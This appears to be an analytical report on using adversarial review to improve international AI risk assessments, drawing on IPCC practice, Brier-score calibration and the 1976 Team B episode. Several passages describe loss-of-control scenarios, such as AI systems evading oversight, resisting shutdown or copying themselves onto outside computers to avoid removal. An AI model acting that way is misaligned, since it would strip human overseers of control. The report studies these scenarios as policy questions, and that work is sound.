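# Structured adversarial review for international scientific assessments of AI risk

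## What is a structured adversarial review, and what is it meant to improve?

In a structured adversarial review, assigned reviewers look for errors in a draft judgment, under rules that everyone knows beforehand. Intelligence agencies, defence ministries and research psychologists have tried versions of it. Expert panels now report to governments on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and it is an open question whether such a review would make their reports more accurate.

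An international panel assessing AI risk will eventually have to write one sentence about an outcome whose probability its members dispute. For example, some members may put the chance of permanently losing human control over AI systems this century at one in five, and others at one in a thousand. A number in between, such as 10%, would be one that nobody on the panel believes. Both groups can easily agree to a phrase like "severe outcomes cannot be excluded" because it commits neither of them to anything, but it gives very little help to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

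### What ordinary review checks

An assessment here means a report for governments in which a panel of experts judges the state of knowledge on a question, without doing new research. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) traces the form back to a United Nations committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955. The best-known panel of this kind is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI, which is to report every year.

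The IPCC is also the best example of what review does. Lead authors, the scientists responsible for a chapter, write a draft from the published literature. Outside experts comment on the first full draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), review is meant to make the report comprehensive, objective and balanced. *Peer Review* (2022), a book chapter by a lead author of the IPCC's sixth assessment, reports that reviewers point out errors, missed literature and misstated results. The three main volumes of that assessment drew nearly 200,000 comments, and the authors had to answer every one. The book chapter's author found the work exhausting but thought it dramatically improved the draft.

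Even after all this checking, a dispute over a probability can remain unresolved. Reviewers compare the draft with the literature, so if the literature rests on a shared assumption, they accept a draft that repeats it as a faithful summary. Authors may also reject a comment because no peer-reviewed publication supports it. For an event without precedent, there is seldom a publication that could settle the probability, so authors may reject an objection to the panel's number for lacking published support that the number also lacks.

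Reviewers of an assessment have less power than journal reviewers because they can suggest changes but cannot recommend rejection. The lead authors remain responsible for the final text. *Peer Review* acknowledges that authors may dismiss comments that dispute the basic framing of an issue unless a sizeable group backs them. Its example is the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming. Many reviewers were uneasy that the draft treated one technique, burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, as workable on a huge scale, but the framing stayed. The report's authors defended it partly by saying that their mandate forbade them to prescribe policy, an answer the chapter's author admits to having sometimes used too.

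After publication, the IPCC's protocol for correcting errors covers only errors of fact or accuracy and expressly excludes differences of opinion with the authors. No one is assigned at any stage to take a single number and try to show that it is wrong.

### The forms of adversarial review

Adversarial review gives somebody that job. Its forms differ in who makes the challenge, what the challengers get to see, and who decides afterwards.

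A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. The advocate usually works inside the team with the same information, and the authors decide what to do with the result. The role comes from the Catholic Church, where Pope Sixtus V created it in the late sixteenth century to gather the arguments against candidates for sainthood. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, describes a 1974 proposal to attach an "artificial" dissent, labelled as such, to American intelligence estimates that passed unanimously year after year. Some officials objected that advocates drift towards extreme positions when everyone knows they are playing a part.

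A red team is a separate group that re-examines a conclusion or plan from the standpoint of an opponent or sceptic. It needs the draft and, for a serious review, the underlying evidence. Whoever commissioned the review decides what to change. People use the term loosely. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* counts devil's advocates as red teams, and the British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) extends the term to almost any independent use of structured critical thinking that improves someone's decisions. AI companies use it for testers who try to make a model misbehave, but in this report a red team tests a judgment.

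In competitive analysis, two teams estimate the same thing from the same evidence and then confront each other. The officials who read both estimates rule on the outcome, not the teams. The most famous case was in the United States in 1976, when a group of outside experts, Team B, challenged the government's own analysts, Team A, over Soviet strategic forces and overstated the threat.

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents jointly design a test or forecast that both agree is relevant to their dispute. The Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania sets out three commitments for participants: to describe the other side's position in terms it would recognise, to agree in advance on a fair test that could change minds, and to publish jointly whoever wins. Building the test together gives both sides equal access. They sometimes work with an arbiter whom both trust,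 and the result of the agreed test should decide the dispute.

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture on the method he named, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman expressed little confidence in that last step. He and his wife, Anne Treisman, also a psychologist, once ran a series of experiments to settle a disagreement about a visual effect. Each time, the loser had agreed beforehand that the test was fair, but within minutes of seeing the result found a reason why it proved nothing. Kahneman thought this happened in good faith, since it is much easier to patch a theory once the awkward result is known. He still valued the method, partly because researchers tend to choose experiments that will favour their own theory, and an opponent proposes ones that may not.

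A dissent note is a published statement by a member or reviewer who rejects a particular judgment, with reasons. The dissenter has seen the same evidence as the authors, nobody rules on the disagreement, and readers have to weigh the two positions themselves. Climate assessments already allow something similar. The procedures of the IPCC (2024) require lead authors to record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Under a principle of the panel, reprinted by the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA (2016), when governments cannot agree on a report, their differing views must be explained and, on request, recorded. These rules usefully make disagreements visible, but they do not test either side's figure.

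### Likelihood, confidence and severity

A challenge to a risk judgment can target its likelihood, confidence or severity, which people often confuse. If an old oak stands beside a house, likelihood is the probability that it falls this winter, perhaps 5%. Confidence is how well founded that estimate is, given the evidence and the agreement among people who know about trees. A tree surgeon who has drilled the trunk and a neighbour who has looked over the fence may both say 5%, but the owner should be much more willing to revise the neighbour's estimate. Severity is how bad the fall would be, which depends on whether the oak leans towards the lawn or the bedroom.

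The IPCC rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales, and the separation matters even more for AI. The most severe outcomes have no track record, so there is little evidence for any probability estimate. A member who estimates one in five and a member who estimates one in a thousand should probably both report low confidence. A hurried reader can easily mistake that low confidence for low likelihood. The opposite mistake is to give an outcome a higher probability because it would be severe. A reviewer who criticizes "the risk" without specifying whether the problem lies in the likelihood, confidence or severity rating makes both mistakes more likely.

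### Calibration and the Brier score

In principle, one can calculate whether a review has improved a likelihood. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen: about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% probability should happen. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Brier (1950) examined 85 forecasts of rain and found that it rained only half the time when the forecaster had given a probability of 80% or more.

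Brier also proposed the score that now bears his name. In its modern form it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original counts the event and its opposite separately, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

Suppose a panel gives 80% to each of ten events and six of them happen. The gap is 0.2 in six cases and 0.8 in four, so the score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. Had the panel said 60%, the score would have been (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. The difference, 0.04, is the square of 0.8 − 0.6, the gap between what the panel said and what happened. This is no accident of the numbers. Whenever a forecaster gives the same probability p to a set of events, and a share f of them happens,

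mean of (p − o)² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is the squared calibration gap, which falls to zero if the panel honestly reports 60%. The second term, 0.24 in this case, does not depend on calibration. To lower it, the panel would have to distinguish the six events from the other four. A forecaster who says 60% ten times is perfectly calibrated here but gives no information about which events to prepare for.

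Squaring also removes the direction of the error. In the example, an estimate of 40% would have received the same penalty as one of 80%. This matters for reviews with a one-sided mandate, meaning an instruction or a choice of members that lets them push an estimate in only one direction. Such a review improves the score only if the draft was wrong in the opposite direction. If the draft was right, every successful push makes the score worse.

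The score also discourages bluffing, because a forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely gets the best average score by saying 60%. Brier warned against forecasting only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

### Outcomes that happen once or never

The arithmetic needs a run of events, but the disputes that most divide AI panels concern a single outcome decades away. Suppose the century ends without a loss of control. The members who put the risk at 0.1% had given that result a probability of 0.999, and those who put it at 20% had given it 0.8. The ratio of these probabilities favours the sceptics by about 1.25 to 1, so an initially undecided observer would end at roughly 56 to 44 in their favour. Pushing the odds past 20 to 1 would take fourteen independent events of this kind, each with the same pair of forecasts and none occurring.

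If the outcome does occur, the evidence points the other way by 200 to 1, but that comes too late to help the panel's readers, who might not survive the very worst outcomes.

The Brier score has its own weakness with rare events, which is that it barely distinguishes between small probabilities. When an event does not happen, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. The scores differ by about one ten-thousandth, although a government might reasonably spend ten times as much on a 1% risk as on a 0.1% risk.

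Accuracy therefore has to be judged on questions that resolve within months or a few years and on which the camps expect different answers. Suppose the worried members give a 60% chance, and the sceptics 20%, that within two years an AI system will copy itself onto outside computers without permission and evade removal for a month. If it happens, the evidence favours the worried members' forecast by 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptics' by 2 to 1. Either result would be stronger evidence of which group forecasts better than an uneventful century would be.

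Results on near-term questions are only indirect evidence about a long-term dispute. Someone can be good at two-year questions and bad at hundred-year ones, and a near-term question helps with the long-term dispute only to the extent that the same causes drive both. The best near-term questions are cruxes, meaning questions whose answer would change the mind of at least one side. The main difficulty is finding them, since scoring them afterwards is easy.

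### Accuracy, openness and acceptance

People who call for a challenge process do not always want the same thing from it. Some want more accurate probability estimates, some want readers to see how widely the panel disagrees and why, and others want governments to accept the report. A dissent note can show disagreement very well without changing any estimate, while a well-run set of near-term forecasts could improve the panel's estimates without affecting whether governments accept the report. A persuasive challenge does not necessarily improve the estimates either, since a red team that writes well can convince readers of a worse one.

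Of the aims of review, acceptance is the most easily mistaken for accuracy, because approval looks like a judgment on the science. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Velasco and colleagues credit this process with securing the political support of 195 governments, but they also say it slows the work and brings negotiation into scientific summaries. More than 400 experts prepared an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, but countries including the United States, Canada and Australia rejected it. Velasco and colleagues consider the assessment rigorous and attribute its rejection to economic interests and entrenched policy positions.

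An AI panel that wanted only acceptance should keep its sentence about outcomes that "cannot be excluded", because every government could approve it. But the sentence is true whether the probability of those outcomes is one in five or one in a thousand, so nobody will be able to score it against what happens.

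## How do international AI reports handle disputed risks now?

Two international bodies now assess AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the United Nations (UN) set up its own scientific panel in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Both warn that people could lose control of AI systems, but neither gives a probability.

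### Who writes the Safety Report, and who decides

The interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The team publishes shorter Key Updates between full editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in the first that the field moves too quickly for one publication a year.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the latest full edition with a team of more than 30 people. Subject experts read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and to senior advisers such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Companies and civil society groups also read it. Bengio had kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but the reviewers in 2026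 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set the rules for the first editions. Under these rules, the chair picks the writers and decides the scope, content and final wording. The chair and the secretariat must seek consensus among the panel members, but if they can't find it, the chair decides on the substance. A government therefore cannot block a sentence, though it can when the IPCC's summaries come up for approval. By 2026 the writers described the panel's role as "technical feedback only". The United States had a nominee in 2024 and 2025 but is not among the countries named in the 2026 edition.

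When the UK government announced these rules, it said they were inspired by the practice of bodies such as the IPCC, but they leave out the IPCC's duty to answer every review comment. The secretariat collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits, and the writers take up feedback where they think it appropriate. Nobody has to publish the comments or the replies. If an AI company asked the writers to soften a sentence about its own models, or a sceptic asked them to soften one about human extinction, an outsider would have no way to learn of the request or how the writers responded.

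### A single dissenter, on tone

Under the 2024 rules, panel members who had seen a near-final version could have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) printed these notes under the heading "Differing views", just after the chair's note. Ciarán Seoighe, of Science Foundation Ireland, is the only person listed there, with two entries.

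In the first, Seoighe found the general tone "excessively negative". Seoighe thought readers might conclude that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report. In the second, Seoighe asked for later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy. Seoighe also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments made before AI systems are developed and deployed, and called their absence a significant omission.

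These are reasonable complaints about emphasis and coverage. But neither is a disagreement about how likely or severe a particular risk is, or about the evidence for it, so neither gives readers a reason to revise their estimates. The complaint about tone is mostly about whether policymakers will listen.

A "Differing views" section no longer appears in the contents of Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, or of the 2026 edition. The right to dissent still seems to exist formally, since the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, last updated in July 2025, includes a promise that the report can note dissenting views. Perhaps no panel member wanted to use that right again, or perhaps the writers met every objection, but outsiders can't tell which without the comments.

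The 2024 rules also allowed too few people to file a note. Only panel members, whom governments and international organisations nominate, could file one. The writers, senior advisers and outside reviewers could not, although the sharpest disputes about AI risk are between researchers. Contributors instead acknowledge their disagreements in general terms. In 2024 and 2025 they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". In 2026 they used milder wording, writing that they "differ on some points". They did not specify a question or name a person in any of these statements.

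### How the Safety Report words the dispute over control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They write that expert opinion on the likelihood of such scenarios "varies greatly". Some experts consider them implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention given their severity. Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, and four for the view that they are not.

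A reader learns from this that there are two camps, but not how far apart they are. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could accept both descriptions, because 1% is implausible in everyday speech and a 1% chance of extinction deserves a great deal of attention. The second description mixes severity into what is supposed to be a statement about likelihood. The citations, six works on one side and four on the other, don't help much either, because they don't measure how many experts hold each view.

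The writers do better on why experts disagree. They trace the dispute to three things, all of which would have to be present for control to be lost:

- AI systems would need the capability, which includes evading oversight, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut them down.
- They would need a propensity to use that capability harmfully, either because someone directed them to or because training had given them goals that nobody intended.
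- People would have to deploy them where they could do damage, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to move money.

Since all three are necessary, the probability of losing control is a product:

P(loss of control) = P(capability) × P(propensity, given capability) × P(deployment, given both)

As an invented example, suppose a worried expert gives the three factors probabilities of 80%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 20%. A sceptic who gives each factor 10% arrives at 0.1%. The first estimate is 200 times the second, although the experts never differ by more than eight times on any single question. The smaller questions are also much easier to argue about with evidence. Bengio and colleagues set out the three factors but put no numbers on them, and they list "uncertainty estimation" for future capabilities and propensities among the gaps in the evidence.

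In the interim edition, Bengio and the other contributors gave a somewhat different explanation. They thought that views on the larger risks often differed because people had different expectations about what steps society would take, how well those steps would work, and how fast AI would advance in the meantime. If that is right, some of the disagreement may not be real. One expert may be estimating the risk if nobody acts, and another the risk after companies and regulators have reacted. The 2026 wording does not separate these two risks, and a survey that mixed them would find a wide range of estimates even among experts who agreed on both.

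The reports have distinguished the probability of harm from its severity since the interim edition, whose glossary defines an AI risk as a combination of the two, but they lack a scale for expressing probability. The 2026 report states that general-purpose AI "will likely automate" a wide range of cognitive tasks, and that a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration are all plausible before 2030. It doesn't tie "likely" or "plausible" to a number in its account of its methods or in its chapters on future capabilities and loss of control. It also states without qualification that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That judgment rested on far more direct evidence than any claim about 2030 could, but the report gives no confidence rating to show the difference.

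### Scenarios and forecasts

The 2026 edition has two additions meant to make its uncertainty more concrete. One is a set of four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical parallel. Progress might stall, as airliner speeds did after 1960, leaving AI systems that do hours of work quickly but unreliably. It might slow down, as the discovery of antibiotics did, and produce useful assistants. It might continue at its recent pace, as progress in computer chips did for five decades, and produce AI systems that could complete many professional tasks that take a person a month. Or it might accelerate, as DNA sequencing did, until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

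The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities. They are useful for planning, because a ministry can check whether its policy would survive each of them. But they have almost no value as a forecast, because they range from stagnation to superhuman performance and so cover almost anything that could happen by 2030.

The other addition is a set of forecasts, some of them from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probability estimates from experts. These can turn out to be wrong, and one already appears to be. The institute's experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% accuracy by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. By July 2026 the UN panel was reporting a best score of 88%. The UN figure covers three of the test's difficulty levels, so the comparison is rough, but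 the experts' middle estimate for 2030 seems to have been about four years too slow. One miss doesn't show that a group is badly calibrated, but it gives readers some evidence for judging the group's next forecast, which a phrase like "varies greatly" can't provide.

Bengio and colleagues also report a pilot study on whether AI could speed up its own development. It asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. That figure presumably belongs to the superforecasters, as the specialists were already above it. If so, evidence that AI systems had reached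 that level would close most of the gap between the two groups. This passage gives more usable information about a dispute than the whole discussion of expert opinion on loss of control, because it reports each group's estimate and identifies evidence that would bring them closer together.

### The United Nations panel

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three years. They serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from governments. They first met in March and elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. After one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, they published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July. Their next annual report should be ready for a UN conference in New York in May 2027, according to beSpacific, a website that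 reposted the UN's announcement.

The panel's members write the report and have full discretion over its content. UN staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance. The panel describes no outside review of the draft and presents the report as a starting point for wider consultation with external experts.

Forty people had only three months to cover subjects ranging from crop forecasts to chatbots and suicide, and the report shows signs of haste. In the summary, the panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the economy chapter the figure is roughly 60% of employment in the United States, and the starting year is 1940. The same chapter gives 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to American productivity growth, while a footnote gives 1.2% as total productivity growth. An ordinary reviewer with a few hours would have caught both errors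 without an adversarial process.

The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. In its disclaimer, the panel claims "a broad consensus" and adds that no member need endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). This is honest, but it applies to the report as a whole, so readers can't tell which claims were disputed or by how many members. One member may have had doubts about a line on farming, or fifteen may have had doubts about loss of control.

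The panel is much firmer than the Safety Report about loss of control. The panel writes that as AI systems gain more freedom to act, the risk of losing control of one or more of them "grows significantly", and that present oversight cannot manage this risk adequately. It reports no dispute among experts about the likelihood, although five months earlier a team led by one of its co-chairs had written that opinion varied greatly.

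Part of the difference may come from how the two groups use the term "loss of control". The Safety Report team reserves it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The United Nations panel sets no such threshold, so its statement might cover a program that is out of control for an afternoon as well as a permanent loss. Few experts would deny that brief losses of control are becoming more likely. A minister who reads both reports will probably not notice that they may be describing different kinds of events.

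The panel also names seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including productivity, employment, the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological weapons, and the effectiveness of governance. Loss of control is not on the list. The panel offers these areas as examples, so the omission does not prove that it considers the matter settled, but a reader could easily think so. The panel has no defined scale for likelihood or confidence that would correct this impression. Its summary warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is as uncommitted as "cannot be excluded".

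The chapter on the economy shows that the panel can do better. It presents forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with falling wages. It then cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and forecasters, and reports where their disagreement came from. Little of it came from differences between scenarios for AI progress. Most arose within each scenario, where experts assumed the same technology but disagreed about what it would do to the economy. This finding is useful even to readers who doubt the survey's numbers, because it suggests that a better forecast of AI capabilities would not bring the experts much closer together.

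### Contributors on different sides

The Safety Report does not name the experts whose disagreements it describes, but some of them helped to write it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani belonged to the writing group in 2026, and their colleague Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. On 10 November 2026 the three published an essay, "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", which argues that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. They do not expect superintelligence to remake society, nor do they defend the status quo. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence would follow.

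Bengio gives advances in capability more weight. Shortly before the January 2025 edition appeared, OpenAI released early test results for its o3 model. In a signed note, Bengio wrote that the trends behind these results could have "profound implications for AI risks", including loss of control. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team assessed the risks. He also admitted that he and many other experts had until recently thought one of the tests was out of reach.

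The two sides agree that capabilities are growing fast but disagree about how much this should change an estimate of harm. This dispute is fairly precise, and evidence could help resolve it. For example, researchers could check how long earlier jumps in capability took to show up in incidents or employment. The 2026 edition includes a version of the dispute, noting that experts disagree about whether the delay between a capability and its wide use will shrink or persist. It doesn't mention that some of those experts are among its contributors.

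### The case for the present practice

There are good reasons for much of this, most obviously speed. The team finished writing the January 2025 edition on 5 December 2024, and the o3 results made parts of the text out of date before it was published. A review cycle of several years, like the IPCC's, would leave the assessment outdated by the time it appeared. The chair's authority over the wording also saves time, and it keeps governments from bargaining over sentences.

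Vague wording also keeps people who disagree working on the same report. Hinton, Russell and Narayanan all put their names to the 2026 edition. If the writers had insisted on giving a probability of losing control of AI, some contributors might have left, and governments would then have received rival reports. A number would also have looked more reliable than it was, because there is little evidence about systems that don't exist yet.

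These arguments support a strong chair and some caution about numbers, but they give much less support to the other habits. The secretariat could publish review comments and replies some months after a report without delaying it. Defining "likely" as a range of probabilities would not oblige anyone to use the word about human extinction. Contributors who can work together despite publishing opposed essays could presumably still do so if each wrote a signed paragraph.

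The vagueness does more harm over time, because disputes do get settled. In 2024 the interim edition reported that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. Two years later the United Nations panel wrote that improvement had not slowed and might be accelerating. The experts who expected a slowdown have been wrong so far. But the interim edition gave no names, dates or probabilities for either view, so a government can't use the result to decide how much weight to give the same experts' views on the loss of control.

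## Why did the 1976 Team B exercise overstate the Soviet threat?

American intelligence estimates of Soviet nuclear forces gave numbers and dates, so historians can check both the estimates and the challenges made to them in 1976 by Team B, a group of outside experts. Team B had access to the secret evidence and debated the government's analysts face to face. Even so, most of its corrections made the estimates less accurate, always by making the threat look larger.

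### Why the estimates came under attack

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) drafted the National Intelligence Estimates, and the intelligence branches of the armed forces and the State Department took part and could record dissents. By the mid-1970s this group had made large errors in forecasting Soviet missile numbers, first too high and then too low. The historian Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that in December 1957, two months after the launch of Sputnik, the estimators thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four. After satellite photographs exposed the mistake, they began to underestimate. The Soviet Union had 1,371 launchers by mid-1970, but in 1964 the estimators had forecast 400 to 700, and even the Air Force, usually the most alarmed of the services, had forecast only 600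 to 900.

The forecasts were low because the estimators assumed that the Soviet Union had little use for more missiles than it needed to deter an attack. This was an odd assumption, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter and had already settled on more than 1,000 missiles.

The CIA recognised the failure on its own. In February 1976 three reviewers finished an internal study of ten years of estimates (Garthoff reprints the study in a companion volume of documents). They admitted that the forecasts of the mid and late 1960s had not conveyed how determined the Soviet leaders were to build a large force. But they found no such problem with recent forecasts of missile numbers, partly because a 1972 arms agreement had capped the number of launchers. By then the open questions were mostly what the missiles could do and what the Soviet leaders wanted them for.

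The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, demanded a challenge because it thought the estimators were still too complacent. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, a retired admiral, asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis". Garthoff writes that William Colby, then the director of central intelligence, rejected the idea. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) gives a milder account, in which Colby, with the unanimous support of the agency heads, proposed that the board first examine an estimate already in preparation and then decide what to do. The board examined it, found weaknesses, and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

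### Who sat on the teams

The three B Teams studied Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, a sympathetic account. "Team B" usually refers to the objectives panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Pipes had four associates and five advisers, among them several generals, the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze and the young official Paul Wolfowitz. They had at most twelve weeks.

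In its report, released as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the panel wrote that its task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimators believed. It added that its members were "deliberately selected" from analysts already known to take a more sombre view than the official consensus. The National Institute for Public Policy reprinted the passage about the task but cut the sentence about the selection.

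Both the question given to Team B and the choice of its members were one-sided. The panel could report that the Soviet threat was larger than the official estimate, or that it had failed to show this, but nobody had asked it to consider whether the estimate was too high.

Team A was a much looser group. Its analysts came from across the government and had already begun work on the regular 1976 estimate when the B Teams were created. They were all treated as doves, even though they disagreed among themselves. Senator Gary Hart pointed out in a separate opinion for the Senate committee that the Defense Department had more people on Team A than either the CIA or the State Department.

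### Debates and leaks

The two sides wrote their drafts separately and then met for three formal confrontations. The technical teams and the government analysts learned from each other, but the debate on Soviet objectives went badly. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate opponents, and nobody closely supervised the procedures of Pipes's panel. The panel also spent much of its effort attacking earlier estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would produce alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

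Someone then leaked Team B's conclusions to the press. On 26 December 1976 the New York Times reported the view that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees", which the Senate committee called incorrect. The committee never found out who was responsible for the leaks, which violated the explicit instructions of both Bush and the board's new chairman. As a result of the leaks, the public first learned of Team B's conclusions in a garbled version, without the evidence or the replies.

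### How the objectives panel reasoned

The panel mainly accused the estimators of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones and so also regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide. Pipes and his colleagues wanted more weight on "soft" evidence such as Soviet military doctrine, and less on satellite photographs and intercepted signals, which could show what the Soviets were building but not why. The criticism had some merit. Garthoff agrees that mirror-imaging distorted the estimates, but his example is that American analysts cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean, and so repeatedly underestimated how many medium-range bombers and missiles the Soviet Union would want for targets in Europe and Asia.

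The panel then replaced one assumption about Soviet aims with another. It started from the belief that Moscow sought global dominance and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and it interpreted the evidence about particular weapons on that basis. For example, the Soviet Union was putting command posts and missile silos under thick concrete. The panel took the hardened command posts as a sign that the Soviets were preparing to fight a nuclear war and did not accept mutual deterrence. But a country that only wants to be able to retaliate also needs its missiles and commanders to survive an attack, so the hardening was not evidence for one theory over the other.

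Better evidence came out after the Cold War, including the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who had advised the Communist Party leadership on the arms industry. Podvig (2008) used them in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*. The papers suggest that the modernisation of the 1970s was mainly meant to preserve the ability to retaliate, and Podvig finds no sign in them that a first strike was an objective. The Soviets put great effort into missiles that could be launched after a nuclear strike on their silos. They also worked on a guided warhead that would have been very useful for a first strike on American missiles, but did not deploy it in those years. Team B could not have seen these papers, but it could have asked which observations would distinguish a retaliatory force from a first-strike one.

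The weakest argument in the panel's report was about detecting submarines. American missile submarines were hard to find, and the official estimators thought the Soviets had little chance of solving the problem within ten years. The panel reasoned that the Soviets must badly want a solution and were spending heavily on methods that did not rely on sound, such as magnetic sensors. It therefore found "the absence of a deployed system by this time" difficult to understand, and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such systems without American intelligence noticing.

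This gets the effect of missing evidence backwards. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% probability to a secret Soviet detection system, and thinks that American intelligence would have an even chance of spotting one. If nothing turns up, the probability should fall:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 11%

If the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, finding nothing would leave the probability that it existed at 20%. That probability could rise only if a search were more likely to find nothing when the system existed than when it did not, and the panel gave no reason to think so. The inference depended on the panel's existing confidence about Soviet intentions.

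The panel also inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet capabilities. The SS-20, a mobile missile for targets in Europe and Asia, shared two stages with an intercontinental missile, so the Soviets could in principle add a third stage and aim it at the United States. The panel believed they would deliberately keep this option open. Hart thought one apparent goal of the exercise was a "worst case" analysis. He saw value in such analysis but did not want it to replace a judgment about what was likely.

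### Bombers and submarines

After most of the records became public, Garthoff reviewed Team B's specific claims and concluded that virtually all its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong.

The clearest test is the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that entered service in the 1970s. Pipes's panel expected perhaps 500 of them by early 1984, but the Soviet Union acquired 235. The panel also overestimated the aircraft's range. It admitted that the evidence could support a purely regional role, because the Soviets had few tanker aircraft and had practised little refuelling in the air. But it argued that with refuelling the Backfire could reach the United States, and noted that the American air force counted the shorter-ranged FB-111 bomber as a strategic weapon. That comparison was the same kind of mirror-imaging the panel had complained about. The Soviets trained and deployed the Backfire for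 regional missions, as the CIA had maintained.

The feared breakthrough against submarines did not come either. But the panel was right to object that the official estimators had in effect put the chance of Soviet success at zero. Zero over ten years is hard to defend for research that the estimators admitted they understood poorly. If the panel had asked them to say 5% instead, it would have improved the estimate, even though the breakthrough never happened. The panel, whose own members had been chosen because they were not neutral, also recommended a fresh study by scientists of "indisputable neutrality as concerns the outcome".

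The panel had new evidence on Soviet military spending from a source who had seen the 1970 budget and put it at twice the American estimate. The panel concluded that the civilian economy did not limit Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. But Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of military spending around that time. In 1982, CIA analysts calculated that it had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976 and that weapons purchases had hardly grown at all. The American estimate of the spending level had been much too low, but correcting it was little help in predicting future spending.

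### The Senate's verdict and the accuracy panel

In February 1978, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its finding that the composition of the objectives panel had predetermined the outcome, because the members came from one segment of opinion. The committee considered outside review of the estimates legitimate and wanted more of it, and it found that the technical B Teams had contributed constructively. It recommended that future panels be broadly representative and more strictly supervised.

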